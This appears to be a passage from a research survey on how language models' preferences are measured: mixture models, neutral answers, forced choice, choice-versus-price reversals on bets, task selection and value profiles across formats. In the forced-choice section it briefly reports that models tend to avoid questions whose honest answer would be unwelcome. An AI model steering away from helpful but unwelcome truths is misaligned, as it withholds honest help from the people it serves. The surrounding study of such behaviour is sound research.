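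The mixture was also compared with only two single scales, both of which give every item the same amount of noise, an assumption the deficit had already ruled out. A Thurstone scale with a separate variance for each item could account for a noisy Denver with one extra number, whereas a mixture needs another 50 scores. Until someone includes such a scale in the comparison, the mixture's gains show only that equal noise is a poor description of the choices.

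### Why the two studies seem to disagree about mixtures

Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce 21 probabilities exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested whether a particular kind of mixture fit new data better than a particular kind of single ranking. The components of Chawla and colleagues' model, including the noise and the coin tosses, are mixtures of rankings in the broad sense, so probabilities that fail the exact test can't fit that model exactly either. The model could still approximate them better than the single ranking does, so both findings could hold for the same choices.

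The two studies also pooled their data differently. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, with a single wording, while Chawla and colleagues combined four wordings and both orders in their component fits. Half the joke prompts gave the model the role of a professional comedian. If a model follows one ranking in that role and another without it, its combined answers will be a mixture of two rankings. Combining the two orders could have the same effect, because order greatly changed the rankings of moral principles. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their own data, a mixture fit four of their five models too. Chawla and colleagues checked the deficit within each wording and order, but not the number of components or the predictive gains, so some of the components may come from differences between the prompts.

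The studies also differed in their items and in how they obtained answers. Each moral choice set had seven scenarios, one for each principle, while the Moral Machine task had 50 pedestrians who differed in age, sex, profession and whether they were crossing legally. Rankings can partly differ in more ways when there are more items with more overlapping features. Wasson and colleagues also switched reasoning off and read the first token, whereas some of the models in the other study reasoned before they answered. A model that reasons may start from a pedestrian's age on one occasion and from the traffic signal on another, which would amount to drawing a different ranking each time.

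The written reasoning could provide a direct test of that possibility by showing which answers came from the same ranking. The mixture model can't show this because it uses only the total number of wins for each pair. If answers that mention age follow one consistent ranking and answers that mention the signal follow another, that would support the mixture's components with evidence other than the choices themselves. Chawla and colleagues suggest this analysis but have not yet done it.

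## Experiments that let the model decline to rank

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to name one option, even if it valued both equally or had no ranking of them. Some researchers have therefore added answers such as "equal", "it depends" or a neutral point in the middle of a scale. These answers allow a model to separate a tie from a weak preference. But a neutral answer can have several causes, some unrelated to how the two options compare.

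### What a neutral answer can mean

An answer of "equal" ranks the two options as tied, but a model might also give this answer when the options differ too little for it to detect.

"It depends" often means that information is missing. Someone who is asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness may want to know whose secret it is and what harm a lie would do, but could still have a firm view about every particular case. A model that ranks the two values differently in different contexts could also answer "it depends".

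"I cannot decide" comes closest to expressing an incomplete or vague preference, but a chooser who has a ranking and can't work out what it implies could also say it. Training might also teach a model to decline certain comparisons, regardless of what it would choose if it had to.

Prompts do not always distinguish between a model's reasons for declining to rank two options. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) offered "equal" as one answer but combined "it depends" and "I cannot decide" in another. Its results can show when a model called two options equal, but not whether its other neutral answers reflected missing context or an incomplete preference.

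### GPT-4o and the value of lives

An earlier experiment showed how much offering a neutral answer can change a result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions, three times each. One version used a four-point scale, on which every answer favoured one country. The other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

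On the four-point scale, the average ratings formed a hierarchy of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how the researcher asks, and that the hierarchy may come from the test rather than from a deep bias in the model.

They averaged ratings, whereas in the original analysis Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another. The unanimous neutral answers may mean that GPT-4o values the lives equally, or that it has learned to decline to rank people by nationality.

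The number of points on a scale doesn't always matter this much. Khan and colleagues also had models rate job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, using scales of four, five and six points. The choice of scale significantly affected ratings on five of six cultural dimensions, but the average ratings on the three scales had a standard deviation below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. (An average can hide a move to the midpoint if equal numbers of ratings move there from both sides.)

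### Twenty-four models with neutral answers available

Mahajan and colleagues compared what models say about values in general with what they choose in particular situations. They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that an earlier team drew from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which of two values should take priority, using five wordings and both orders. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must take one of two actions. For example, reporting a lie in a clinical trial might count for truthfulness, and letting it continue in order to save a life might count for protection and care. They asked both kinds of question with and without the neutral answers, at temperature zero.

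When models could give neutral answers, they did so on 48.2% to 100% of the abstract questions, depending on the model. Some, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly answered "depends".

Results on the dilemmas were different and varied by model family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action. Versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time.

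Missing context is a good explanation for many of the neutral answers to abstract questions, because "privacy or truthfulness?" leaves out nearly everything that would matter. It is a weaker explanation for neutral answers to the dilemmas, which describe specific situations. A model that still answers neutrally almost every time may be doing so out of habit, and the differences between model families suggest that training plays a part. The wording could also contribute, because the dilemma prompt defined "equal" as both actions being "equally valid/invalid", and a model could judge two actions morally equal while still tending to choose one of them.

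### How dropping neutral answers changes the match

Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from its stated preferences and once from its choices in the dilemmas, leaving all neutral answers out of both rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings matched. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

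| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

They attribute the rise to neutral answers filtering out weak comparisons. This is plausible because, at temperature zero, something as minor as an option's position can decide a near tie, and counting these arbitrary wins partly scrambles the ranking. The comparisons that remain without them are more likely to predict other choices.

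But the wording may have changed along with the options. The original forced prompts included questions such as which value is more important to uphold, while the new ones asked which should take priority when two values conflict. A better test would keep the answers to the forced prompts and drop only the pairs that the same model called neutral when it had that option. If the match rose just as much, dropping those pairs would explain the increase.

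Leaving out neutral answers also discards evidence that two values are close. Suppose a model gives ten answers about each of two pairs:

| Pair | First value wins | Second value wins | "Equal" | First value's win rate, neutral answers dropped | Win rate, "equal" counted as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and creativity | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Privacy and adaptability | 1 | 0 | 9 | 100% | 55% |

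Dropping the neutral answers makes the model's preference for privacy over adaptability look stronger than its preference for truthfulness over creativity, even though it answered "equal" for privacy and adaptability nine times out of ten. Mahajan and colleagues argue that keeping neutral answers would create too many ties for a full ranking. Counting "equal" as half a win would reduce the distortion, but "depends" has no comparable score because it does not imply that the two values are close.

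The low match in the last condition is hard to interpret for a related reason. When a model answers neutrally in 98% of the dilemmas, only 60 choices remain from which to rank 16 values. Those 60 dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical, since something about them led the model to choose when it usually didn't. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this condition.

The relationship with capability also depends on the format. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had a better match when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (rank correlation 0.58). When all questions forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2 and not significant. The 0.58 result is fragile, because an ordinary correlation on the same data was 0.42 and not significant.

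### Why some researchers still force a choice

Mahajan and colleagues also give the main argument for forced choice. A model that is free to endorse two good values, such as honesty and helpfulness, doesn't show which it would prioritize until it has to give one up. This matters in practice because an AI system that allocates a hospital bed or shortlists an applicant may not be able to answer "it depends".

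A neutral option can also hide the behaviour being studied. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that, when models choose which tasks to do, they tend to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even when that answer would help. Such a model could use "no preference" to avoid the same questions in a survey. On this view, the hierarchy of countries on the four-point scale is a real disposition that the midpoint hides.

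The argument against forcing a choice is that it can change the answers. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which models moved from "protective" to "personal" values once they no longer had to pick one of two options. A forced choice also produces an answer even when the chooser has no preference, as when someone takes the nearer of two identical tins of soup.

Forced choices better predict what a model will do when it has to act, and neutral answers better predict what it will do when it can decline or refer the decision to a person. Neither format alone shows whether the model has a ranking, so using both on the same pairs would be more informative. If a model calls two options equal and its forced choices, averaged over both orders, split evenly, there is little preference behind the neutral answer. If it picks one of them 90% of the time, it has a disposition that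 needs explaining, and the next step is to test whether the model would give anything up for that option. If the disposition only breaks ties, a small improvement in the other option should change the choice.

### Neutral answers as a trained habit

GPT-4o was neutral about nationality, but not in every choice between lives. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When the models had the option to flip a coin, they rarely chose it, while people who answered the same questions chose it much more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models but less often than people.

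Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with one of four statements: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. These statements separate some of the meanings that "depends / cannot decide" combines. The models still rarely chose them, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Models may treat age and drinking as legitimate grounds for a choice, but not nationality. If so, a "no preference" answer between two countries partly reflects a rule about which comparisons to make, and is weaker evidence that the model values the two options about equally.

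Further training can change how often a model declines. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were coin flips. None of the four had chosen the coin before this training. Afterwards they chose it often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also did not choose the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped it.

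These mismatches could occur even if the models learned something about hard cases. If a quarter of people flip a coin in each case, a model that flips at the same rate will do so in only a quarter of the cases where a given person does. But the experiment shows that a few thousand examples can make indecision common in a model that never expressed it, without making it a reliable sign of a hard choice.

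A model can also disclaim preferences after making a definite choice. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking immediate sum. It switched to waiting when the immediate sum fell to 14 cents. When asked how it knew, it answered that it had no personal preferences and had followed a model of how people usually decide. That may fairly describe the source of the choice, but the switching point is still definite.

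### Recognising incomparable options in someone else's ranking

When a model answers "cannot decide", it is hard to check whether that is true of its own preferences, because there is no independent record of them. Researchers can, however, check whether a model recognises a gap in a ranking that someone else has written down. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B.

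In one task, the models compared bundles of items. Suppose a person ranks four dishes, from best to worst, as pizza, sushi, burgers and tiramisu. This ranking does not settle whether they would prefer pizza and tiramisu or sushi and burgers, because the first pair contains both the best dish and the worst. Across three types of ranking, the models' answers reflected this in at most 20% of cases. In at least 80%, they picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item. They were right 85% to 100% of the time when one bundle was clearly better, so the task itself was not too hard for them.

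The models usually did not say they were assuming that a person cares most about their favourite dish, though the assumption itself is not absurd. Marking answers correct when they stated the assumption raised no model's score by more than 17 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B did better when the information was visibly missing. When one of the items to compare did not appear in the ranking at all, they identified the answer as unknown in 33% to 53% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% for incomparable bundles. If models treat their own choices in the same way, an answer of "depends" is more likely to indicate missing information than options that cannot be ranked.

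The other task gave the models 150 comparisons among 100 items, such as "a is preferred to b" and "b is preferred to c". A chain of these comparisons can rank two items that were never compared directly. If no chain links two items, the pair is incomparable. The comparable pairs each needed a chain of nine comparisons. The table shows how often each model answered correctly, with and without a list of answers that included "not enough information to decide".

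| Model | Incomparable pairs, open question | Incomparable pairs, listed answers | Comparable pairs, open question | Comparable pairs, listed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |

With the listed answers, all four models look perfect on incomparable pairs, but only Gemini could tell those pairs apart from comparable ones. If half the pairs in a test were incomparable, and Claude's only errors were wrongly choosing "not enough information", only 60% of its "not enough information" answers would be right. Under the same assumptions, the figure for GPT-5.2 would be 53%, slightly above the 50% it would get by always giving that answer.

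GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B found every answer when the chain was three long, so their "cannot tell" answers on longer chains came from an incomplete search, not from a gap in the ranking. Similarly, a model might say it cannot rank two complicated outcomes by its own values because the comparison is hard to work out, even though it would reach the same answer every time if it reasoned for longer.

### Accurate reports of neutrality beside choices that lean

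An experimenter can also tell a model that a person is indifferent and see how it chooses for that person. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them play users who strongly liked or disliked risk. In one question, the user had to choose between a phone case in vivid tangerine and one in muted pewter. The prompt either left out the user's taste in colour, stated that the user preferred one kind of colour, or stated that the user had no preference.

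Ren and colleagues changed only the attitude to risk and measured how far the choice probability moved, counting a move of more than 15 percentage points as a shift. Across 477 test cases, which also covered a pair of traits unrelated to risk or colour, at most 3.6% shifted when the user had a stated preference. When the user was declared neutral, 37.7% to 76.3% shifted, depending on the model.

Ren and colleagues' measure requires only that an indifferent model's choice probabilities stay the same when something irrelevant changes. It avoids the common assumption, made in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, that an indifferent model without position bias should give each option half the probability. For example, someone with no colour preference may always take the pewter case because it is nearer, but learning that they like risky investments should not change which case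 they take.

The models noticed the statement of neutrality. On a second set of 160 questions, each put to five models, they correctly reported it at least 90% of the time and still shifted their choices in 515 of 800 combinations. The direction of the shifts was also consistent. In the main test, where choices shifted both with a neutral statement and with no statement, the two shifts went in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases.

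Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the point where the model compares the options. Blocking the model from using the description of risk at that point reduced the shifts by 72% to 88%. A stated taste for muted colours strongly favours the pewter case and outweighs the association between risk and bright colours. When the statement is neutral, the association determines the choice.

This weakens one argument for forced choice. Consistent forced choices after a neutral answer do not prove that the neutral answer was false, because they may come from an association that determines the choice only when nothing else separates the options. The description of risk-loving users gives them no preference for tangerine, but a researcher who saw only the choices might conclude that they have one and that their neutral reports conceal it.

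The result does not show that models report their own indifference accurately, because the prompt in this experiment stated the right answer, and models have no such statement of their own values to read. Ren and colleagues also let the models answer that the user was indifferent, but this did not solve the problem. Either the shifts stayed large or, in OLMo-2-32B, the description of risk lost more than 70% of its effect on questions that really were about risk.

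### Following up a neutral answer

A neutral answer is more useful as the start of a test than as its result. Suppose A and B are again the car and the holiday, and a model answers that it has no preference. The experimenter can improve each option slightly in turn, as in the small-improvement argument, and ask again with the same answer choices. The table gives the expected results for a model that clearly prefers each improved option to the original.

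| Cause of the neutral answer | After a small improvement to either option | After larger improvements or more facts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | The improved option wins both times | It keeps winning |
| Difference too small to notice | The improved option wins at least once | It wins both times |
| Incomplete preference | Neutral both times | Neutral up to the edge of the gap, then a sudden switch |
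| Vague preference | Neutral or mixed answers | A gradual switch |
| Missing context | Neutral both times | The missing facts settle the choice |
| Habit of declining | Neutral both times | Still neutral |

The hardest causes to separate are an incomplete preference and a habit of declining to rank only on certain subjects. For example, a model that declines to compare lives across countries may prefer saving 11 people to saving 10 in the same country, yet stay neutral between 11 people in one country and 10 in another, whichever country has the 11. An incomplete preference would produce the same answers. Raising the 11 to 1,000 would help separate the two causes, because few plausible incomplete preferences would leave 1,000 lives and 10 lives unranked. A model that still answers "no preference" is more likely to be following a rule about the subject. Forcing a choice on the same pairs would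 then show whether the numbers affect its choices.

The other test lets the chooser delay the decision for a small fee. Economists have used it with people because someone who is indifferent between the options has no reason to pay. A model could take the car now, take the holiday now, or pay $50 to choose between them later.

The design needs some changes for language models. A person can think during a delay, but a model does nothing between prompts, so the delay has to come with something the model can use, such as further facts or room for longer reasoning. The experimenter should also include pairs of identical options. Difficulty ranking can't justify paying to postpone a choice between two identical cars, so a model that pays anyway is showing a habit of avoiding commitment. Varying the fee would be another check, because a model that pays $500 as readily as $5 is probably ignoring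 the fee.

No one appears to have published either test on a language model's own neutral answers. The closest design is in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which attached coin costs and rewards to the options Claude models could choose, but not to deferring the choice. According to its discussion, the models may sometimes have picked whichever action paid more coins, without weighing the coins against their other preferences. In a deferral experiment, a model that did this would never pay to wait, so it would look indifferent about everything. Deducting the fee from the car and the holiday themselves would reduce this risk, because the model would not have to value a separate currency.

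## Comparing choices with prices, performed tasks and free answers

Besides forcing a choice between two options or allowing a neutral answer, researchers can ask a model to price each option, do the task it picks, work towards an outcome it ranks highly, or write freely about what it would do. If choices are noisy readings of one ranking, these other methods should mostly give the same order and differ mainly where options are close. If one method regularly favours one kind of option, the ranking is partly a product of the method.

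### How far noise alone can separate choices from prices

The best-known disagreement of this kind appears in studies of people. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets such as an 80% chance of $15 and a 40% chance of $30. Both are worth $12 on average, but the first is safer. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and fewer did the opposite. Loomes and Pogrebna call this "preference reversal" an unsettling regularity, and many researchers took it as evidence that people construct their preferences to suit the question.

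O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone slightly prefers the safer bet and picks it 80% of the time. Naming a price is harder, so their prices are noisier, and they price the safer bet higher only 60% of the time. The same stable preference produced both figures. If the noise is symmetric, a stable preference requires only that a person's two figures are both above 50% or both below it.

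Group averages can fail to meet even that condition. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the safer bet and 40% strongly prefer the riskier one. If the first group picks the safer bet 95% of the time but prices it higher only 55% of the time, and the second group never picks it or prices it higher, the totals are 57% for choices and 33% for prices. The group appears to reverse its preference even though each person's preference is stable. A language model that draws one of several rankings at random for each answer could produce the same result.

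When O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments under their strongest assumptions, only 20% differed reliably from what stable preferences allow. In a second dataset, which linked each person's choices to that person's prices, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings, assuming bell-shaped noise and differences between people. Choices were more cautious than prices in about half the groupings and less cautious in the rest. Linking answers pair by pair is therefore much more informative than comparing totals.

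### Models that choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher

In May 2026, a researcher ran the classic test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, some with nearly equal average payouts and some in which one bet was modestly better. Each model chose between the bets in one call and named a selling price for each bet in separate calls. Each question was asked ten times. The models had no memory between calls, so they could not adjust a price to fit an earlier choice.

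Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer bet is higher than one for the riskier bet, counting ties as half. The experiment's main measure is

> Inconsistency rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers choosing the safer bet and pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. Some of this disagreement could come from pairing random answers, so the researcher also calculated the smallest disagreement that any pairing would leave. This is the difference between c and v, which is 45% here.

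| Average over four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The inconsistency rate of 48.4% means little by itself, because random answers would give 50%. But random answers would split evenly between the two directions, while the models' disagreements went in the classic direction about four times as often as in the other. With ten random answers per question, the smallest possible disagreement would also average only about 16%.

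More reasoning removed most of the random part of the inconsistency. The smallest possible disagreement fell only from 34.2% to 27.1%, while the amount by which the inconsistency rate exceeded it fell from 14.2 to 3.6 percentage points. All four models became more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, with Claude Opus 4.7 improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The settings differ between companies, so this ranking does not show which model benefits most from a given amount of reasoning.

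The same-side condition is easier to apply when the inconsistency rate is written as ½ − 2(c − ½)(v − ½). For a single pair, the rate exceeds 50% only when choices and prices favour different bets. The average of 30.7% could come from complete reversals on about three pairs in ten, or from firm choices of the safer bet on every pair, combined with somewhat noisy prices. The average of 48.4% is harder to explain by noise. If no pair exceeded 50%, choices or prices would have to split almost evenly on nearly every pair. It is more likely that some pairs are true reversals, and the rates for individual pairs would show how many.

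The experiment included pairs with nearly equal average payouts, but the published results combine all 28 pairs, so they do not show whether reversals become rarer as the gap in value grows. Eight further pairs, in which one bet was better in every respect, produced few inconsistencies. Those pairs were easier both because the options were further apart and because probability and payout did not conflict. Equal average payouts also do not guarantee a near tie, as Marks and Vollberg's gambles showed.

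A sharper test would raise the riskier bet's prize until the model chose each bet half the time, then ask it to price both. If the model used one ranking with symmetric noise, its prices for the two bets should also tie at that prize. If the choices tied at a prize of $36 and the prices tied at a prize of $27, the $9 difference would measure how far asking for prices instead of choices shifts the ranking. The test would not show why the ranking shifts. Asking for a price may draw attention to the size of the prize, and the models may also have learned the pattern from published studies of people.

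### Prices that should agree with each other

Two kinds of price can also be inconsistent with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and a second offer.

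Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for flight X, which costs $250, and up to $400 for flight Y, which costs $300. Flight X leaves the person $50 better off and flight Y $100, so raising Y's price by $50 should make the two equally attractive. If the model is asked directly how much Y's price could rise before that point, and its answers average $120, the two figures differ by $70. Asking more times averages out random variation but does not remove this difference.

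Ford and colleagues found large, persistent discrepancies, particularly between the two types of question, and concluded that no single set of dollar values reproduces the answers. Their test assumes that a dollar off the price is always worth a dollar to the person. It also concerns a model's judgement of someone else's tastes, so it is more relevant to the method than to what the models themselves rank highly.

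The study's use of dollars shows why near ties matter, although it does not isolate them. A $70 discrepancy can reverse the order of two offers only if they differ by less than $70. Reversals therefore cluster near ties even when a steady bias causes them, so finding them there does not show that they are random. Showing that also requires checking whether they go equally often in both directions.

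### Single tasks and sequences of tasks

Another experiment tested whether a model's preferences for single tasks predict its choices between sequences of tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among 12 tasks, including writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning to sabotage nuclear plants, doing nothing and doing anything they liked. In some prompts each option was one task, and in others it was two tasks in a row. The models did not have to carry out the tasks they chose.

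The researcher fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to the choices and set "do nothing" to zero. If ratings add up, a task rated 1 followed by a task rated 2 should be rated 3. The sums correlated imperfectly with the ratings of the sequences. In Haiku's ratings, "do nothing" ranked below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks, which is impossible if ratings add up, because the sum of positive ratings is positive. This is not necessarily a contradiction, since someone may be happy to do one short job but would rather do nothing than do two.

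Each task was consistently rated either better or worse than doing nothing across both models and both answer formats, free-form and fixed, but the sizes of the ratings often differed. In free-form answers, the models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left those ratings uncertain.

These comparisons are mostly between options that are far apart. Ten of the tasks were the five an earlier Claude model had liked most and the five it had liked least. A model that avoided harmful tasks but had no ranking among the harmless ones would still give them all the right signs, and its ratings for sequences would still correlate with the sums.

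### Making models perform what they choose

The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* had to do the tasks they picked. They named "A" or "B" on the first line and then started work. In one experiment they chose between questions from Quora, and in another between work assignments from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off work on the assignments after 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

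A third experiment offered models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, like sorting, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. Because the longer version was always twice as long, the experiment measured a broad aversion to tedious work but not how small a difference in length a model would act on.

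The researchers measured strength of preference by taking the fitted choice probability for each pair, removing the effect of position, and averaging the distance from one half across pairs. A score of 0 means every pair is an exact tie, and 0.5 means every choice is certain. Strength correlated with capability at 0.51 for the questions and 0.55 for the work assignments. Circular choices also became rarer as capability rose, though the earlier caveat about position bias applies here.

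Like average confidence, this measure cannot distinguish larger differences in value from less noise. The design also leaves out many likely near ties because it compared questions only across categories, so two requests for troubleshooting were never compared. Nor did it sample each model's choices on the 900 question pairs repeatedly, which is needed to measure individual choice probabilities. The findings support a real order among broad types of task, but provide little evidence about how finely models rank similar ones.

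The researchers also did not compare these choices with hypothetical choices between the same tasks, so the results do not show that having to do the work changes what a model picks. They do allow one comparison across methods, between free writing and forced choice. The researchers let the models write about anything, then wrote Quora-style questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the other types. This category often led the others by hundreds of points, on a scale where a 600-point lead means a 97% chance of being chosen, so the two methods agree about a large difference.

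Comparisons with what models say about their own decisions are less encouraging. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely various outcomes were and what they would decide. They then inferred from the decisions how heavily the models weighed each bad outcome, and checked whether the models could describe that weighting. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes the models' internal coherence in this study as only moderate. In *Mind the Gap*, the match between stated and revealed rankings depended heavily on whether the models could give neutral answers.

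### Working for a preferred outcome

A model might rank an outcome highly without doing anything to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted Thurstone scales to the choices of seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. Each of the 28 scales predicted at least 85% of held-out choices, with an average of 94.4%.

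The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

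If the rankings motivated the models, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompts in three other ways, to check that prompts could affect the quality of the writing at all.

| Difference between the two prompts | Which text's wins are counted | Share of untied comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
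| With or without an appeal to make a great effort | Appeal to effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the effect could be zero. None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable benefit, but the appeal to effort worked in 25 of them. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices do not show that its preferences act as incentives or affect its behaviour elsewhere.

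The outcomes came from opposite ends of each ranking, so near ties cannot explain this result. The advantage did not grow reliably with the gap in fitted value, although the win rate was 57.3% in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie, so a very small effect could have gone unnoticed.

The result also does not show that the rankings are vague or noisy. A model with a perfectly sharp ranking might write equally well for every sponsor because it was trained to do good work regardless. Another possible reason is that the model compares two outcomes in a forced choice but sees only one while writing. That cannot be the whole explanation, since harmful outcomes also appeared alone and still lowered the quality. However, developers probably trained the models specifically against harmful causes, and are unlikely to have trained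 them to try harder for one nationality than another.

### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situation

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats using 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations, 15 of them base models not trained to follow instructions. The models rated each possible response alone on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They also chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answer without seeing any options.

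For one situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to personal growth and building a support network. But when it chose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons, four in each order, so position bias cannot explain why the ratings and choices disagreed. Its free answer recommended a lawyer and a plan.

In the median of the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the higher-rated response won about 70% of the time, counting tied ratings as half a win. The relationship was positive in all 17, and ten met the researchers' full requirements for a reliable result across the four sets of situations. Tied ratings could account for much of the shortfall from 100%. For example, if two in five pairs had tied ratings and the higher-rated response won 83% of the rest, the score would be about 70%. The paper does not break down the choices by the size of the rating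 gap, so it does not show whether disagreements are concentrated where ratings are close.

Later, the models chose between their own free answer and each of the prewritten responses. Chetvergov and colleagues scored a pair +1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the other response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. They kept the zeros in the average. A model that picks its own answer in 70 pairs and the other response in 10, and switches with the order in 20, scores 0.60. Dropping the 20 unstable pairs would raise the score to 0.75 and make the preference look firmer than it is.

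All 17 configurations that met the requirements favoured their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. A pair scores zero when the model's choice changes with the order, but the zero does not show why it changed. Because the score is an average, 0.79 could mean that the model chose its own answer in 79% of pairs and changed its choice with the order in 21%. It could also mean that the model chose its own answer in 89.5% of pairs and the other response in 10.5%, with no changes. Publishing the share of zeros would give a rough count of the near ties. Even a firm preference for its own answer may not reflect a shared set of values, because a model may favour its own style or a more detailed text.

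To compare values across formats, the researchers used other models to score each response for Schwartz's ten basic values. The median rank correlation between a configuration's value profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. Profiles from a separate 40-item questionnaire were almost uncorrelated with those from free answers (0.04).

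The weaker match with free answers may partly come from the scoring. Ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses, but every free answer is a new text, and different scoring methods often disagreed about which value it expressed most. Three human annotators also agreed only moderately on a sample of 200 answers. No configuration had as much scored text as the researchers required in all four sets of situations, so they do not claim that a model has, or lacks, one set of values across formats.
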